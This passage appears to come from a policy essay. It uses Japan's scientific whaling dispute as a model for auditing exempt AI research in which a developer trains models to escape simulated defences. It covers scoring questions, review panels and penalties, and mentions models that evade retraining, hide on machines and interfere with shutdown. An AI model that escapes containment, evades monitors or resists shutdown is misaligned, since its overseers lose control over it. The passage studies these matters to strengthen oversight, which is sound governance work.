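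Expert reviewers concluded that Japan's new proposal did not demonstrate a need to kill whales, according to Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015). Japan issued permits before the scientific committee had finished its review. In a joint statement published by the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 36 countries, a majority of those at the commission's meeting, judged that the programme was not for scientific research. They could only ask Japan to stop the killing. Australia could not repeat its lawsuit because in October 2015 Japan had excluded disputes about "living resources of the sea" from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction (Government of Japan, 2015).

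In December 2018 the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) announced that the country would leave the convention and resume commercial whaling the following July. Japan stopped whaling in the Southern Ocean, and its commercial whalers now work in its own waters. Japan Today's *Japan lands 1st catch of year as whaling season begins off Hokkaido* reports that whalers caught 88 minke whales the previous year, from a quota of 144.

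Japan stopped killing whales for science in the Antarctic when it returned to commercial whaling, but that alone doesn't prove the research had been a pretext. The Institute of Cetacean Research says that a major focus of its work was always to gather data for sustainable commercial whaling within the International Whaling Commission, and that reason disappeared when Japan left. The International Court of Justice's judgment did reduce the killing, but Japan also learned from it which weaknesses to correct in its next proposal. Japan was free to choose whether to accept the court's jurisdiction, and it soon withdrew its acceptance for disputes of this kind.

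### Five questions for an AI project

The court's test suits AI because it does not require proof of motive. A reviewer can compare the plan with its stated aim, and both with what happened. An authority could ask five questions.

**Does the sample size fit the hypothesis?** In Case B, the sample includes both the attempts used to test the model and the practice runs used to train it. Suppose the developer expects an instructed model to get past the simulated defences in 1 per cent of attempts and a trained one in 5 per cent. It needs about 280 attempts by each model, by the standard formula, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent would take about 2,300 attempts by each. A developer that wants more attempts can get them by claiming to need a finer measurement, much as Australia said Japan had chosen its statistics to reach a sample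 of 850 whales. The reviewer should ask why the finer measurement matters.

**Is the model more capable than the research question requires?** The necessity test covers this before approval, but the answer can change during a project. If a weaker model has exposed a flaw in a firewall, the developer has no reason to try a stronger model before fixing the flaw.

**Does the project report detection results?** A project that says it is testing defences should report what the defences caught and missed. If escape scores have risen over several months of training and there is no such report, the project would resemble Japan's JARPA II whaling programme, which killed about 3,600 minke whales under a research exemption and produced two peer-reviewed papers.

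**Do data or weights reach product teams?** Some findings should reach them. The people who secure a commercial product need to know about a flaw in its shutdown control, but they don't need the model trained to escape or the records of its successful attempts.

Evasion that is more robust than the study requires may be a sign of prohibited work. To test one network's defences, a developer may need a model that is good at attacking that network, but does not need one that also survives attempts to retrain it or can hide on machines unlike any in the study.

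Each of these signs can appear in honest work, and an authority that treats it as proof may do damage.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Cost of a false accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Very large sample | The effect is rare, or early results were noisy | Researchers choose samples too small to show anything |
| Unusually capable model | Weaker models failed at the task for lack of skill | Nobody tests defences against realistic attackers |
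| No detection result | The detector failed, or publishing the result would help attackers | Researchers stop reporting failures |
| Contact with product teams | Engineers are repairing the flaws that the study found | Known flaws stay in products on sale |
| Very robust evasion | A detector that catches only clumsy models is of little use | Auditors trust tools that have passed only easy tests |

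The most useful result of Kane and colleagues' experiment was that the planted traits got past ten known techniques. An authority that counted only successful detectors would have given that work less credit. The authority should therefore ask for a result about detection, whether good or bad, and accept confidential reports when publication would be dangerous.

### Scoring two versions of Case B

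Suppose the developer has completed the smaller comparison with Qwen3.6-27B, found that escape training made a large difference, and received approval for the frontier model. The developer's stated aim is to learn whether its defences stop a model trained to escape as reliably as one instructed to escape. A reviewer scores each question 0 if this aim explains what the developer did, 1 if it might explain it given more evidence, and 2 if it does not. Both versions below are invented.

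| Question | Sound version | Score | Suspect version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Tests each model 280 times at set pauses; stops when the answer is clear | 0 | Completes all 125,000 practice runs without a test, then asks for more | 2 |
| Capability | Uses a frontier model already on sale | 1 | Switches to a stronger unreleased model and gives no reason | 2 |
| Detection result | Reports which defences failed, repairs them and tests again | 0 | Reports only the model's rising success rate | 2 |
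| Product teams | Sends them descriptions of the flaws | 0 | Sends records of successful escapes to the coding-agent team | 2 |
| Robustness | Trains on copies of the network under test | 0 | Trains on 40 unrelated networks | 1 |
| **Total** | | **1** | | **9** |

If the sound version answers its question after 25,000 practice runs, it uses 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of its allowance. It still scores 1 for capability because an older model might have been enough. The suspect version scores only 1 for robustness because training on many networks has a legitimate use. Researchers learn little about the defences from a model that has memorised one network, and the developer might be able to show that this was why it trained on many.

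The authority should use the total to decide where to look, not to decide the case, because one fact can matter more than all the others. If the coding-agent team trains a commercial model on those escape records, the developer has broken paragraph 1 of the model clause, whatever its score on the other questions. The score is also better at finding careless abuse than careful abuse, because a developer that has read the questions can design a dishonest project to score well, just as Japan's second proposal had a smaller target that its whalers could meet.

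A single sign is also too weak a basis for punishment, because most of the projects that show it may be honest. Suppose 5 of 100 approved projects are abusive, and a sign appears in 80% of the abusive projects and 10% of the honest ones. The authority would then flag 4 abusive projects and 9 or 10 honest ones. If it required two such signs and they occurred independently, about three quarters of the flagged projects would be abusive. But the signs are unlikely to be independent, because an ambitious honest project may well have both a large sample and a capable model. The authority therefore has better grounds for questioning flagged projects than for accusing them of abuse.

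The score is best at detecting false purpose. It can reveal diversion only if someone records where data and weights go, and it may miss a by-product entirely. In the sound version, the developer might discover a reward method that makes any agent more persistent, including agents that aren't meant to evade anything. This discovery wouldn't change any answer in the table, so the authority would learn about the method only if the developer reported it. The exemption therefore has to make honest reporting safe for the developer.

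### Who should judge

The developer cannot be the final judge of whether its work is research. The court applied the same reasoning to Japan when it held that whether killing a whale serves research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". A company's own ethics board may understand its project better than anyone else, but it has too much to lose from a finding of abuse. The officials who approved the project are also a poor choice, because finding abuse would mean admitting their own mistake.

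A standing panel of three to five people would be better. It should include a machine-learning researcher, a security specialist and someone who knows how to design experiments, and nobody on it should work for the developer or a competitor. The panel could examine the model and the records on site, and would have perhaps 30 days to report. A much larger body representing every interest would probably do worse. When the whaling commission's scientific committee reviewed the plan for JARPA II, 63 participants declined to take part because the committee had not finished reviewing the earlier programme.

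The developer should have to explain its choices to the panel, as Japan did to the court, because it wrote the plan and holds the records. If it cannot, the authority can reduce or end the developer's permission. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors should have to prove in an ordinary court that the defendant knew the work fell outside the exemption. A poor explanation of a sample size does not prove that.

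International exemptions need further safeguards because governments may want to shield their own companies. A treaty could forbid countries from issuing permits until outside review is complete, and require any country using the exemption to accept the jurisdiction of the court or tribunal. A country could still leave the treaty, as Japan left the international whaling convention, but it would have to do so openly and would lose any benefits of membership.

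### Penalties for each problem

A developer that states a false purpose should face the ban's full penalties, because it was never doing exempt research. It should also lose its eligibility for future exemptions, and the authority should take control of the AI model. Within the developer, the penalties should fall on the people who knew the stated purpose was false. Under paragraph 7 of the model clause, a junior engineer who reasonably believed it was true remains protected.

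The penalty for diversion should fall mainly on whoever diverted the work. If the coding-agent team in the suspect version knowingly used the escape records, its managers should be penalised, and the researchers should be penalised only if they helped or ignored it. If a thief took the weights, the developer should be liable only if it had neglected the security it promised. A fine may not deter a company that has gained a valuable product, so the authority should also be able to order the company to withdraw and delete any model trained on diverted material. Because that can be very expensive, the panel should first establish that the company actually used the material in training.

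A developer should not be penalised for an unforeseen by-product that it reports promptly. The authority may still need to restrict publication, tighten security or stop the project, but it should describe these measures as precautions. If a developer instead finds a powerful evasion method, tells nobody and carries on, it has chosen to create a risk, and withdrawing its permission would be proportionate. Prosecution should be reserved for those who then use the method for a prohibited end or lie to inspectors about it.

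### When fear of abuse stops useful research

A strict authority could prevent nearly all abuse by refusing nearly all applications. But companies would still sell agents that interfere with shutdown by accident, as in Case C, and auditors would have fewer tested ways of finding the fault. This harm is easy to overlook because it comes from detectors that discouraged researchers never built. If a model escapes from an exempt laboratory, however, everyone will know which official approved the work.

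Claims that oversight will end useful research also deserve scepticism. Weeks before the revelations of 2001, the United States rejected a protocol to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Brugger, a Defense Department spokesperson told reporters it would "make it very hard to do biodefense". That may have been true, but an agency with secret projects would have had reason to say it even if it wasn't. An AI authority should ask researchers who make this complaint which rule stopped which experiment. It should also publish how many applications it refuses, delays and approves, so that others can judge.

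Accusations can also be made for reasons other than exposing a violation. Leitenberg describes a Soviet campaign, begun in 1949, that falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, told Brugger that marginal violations rarely become big issues unless someone takes them up "for rather extraneous reasons". An AI company might accuse a rival in order to delay its safety research or see its methods. The panel should therefore hear complaints in private, and the authority should name the developer only after a finding, unless the public is in danger.

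While the panel investigates, the authority should first stop anything whose effects it could not reverse. In the suspect version of Case B, it should immediately stop the transfer of weights and escape records, because it can't recall copies once they have spread. It should also pause escape training, because further training would make the model more dangerous. The developer could keep the existing model sealed and continue to analyse its test results. If the panel cleared the developer after 30 days, the developer would have lost a month of training but no data.
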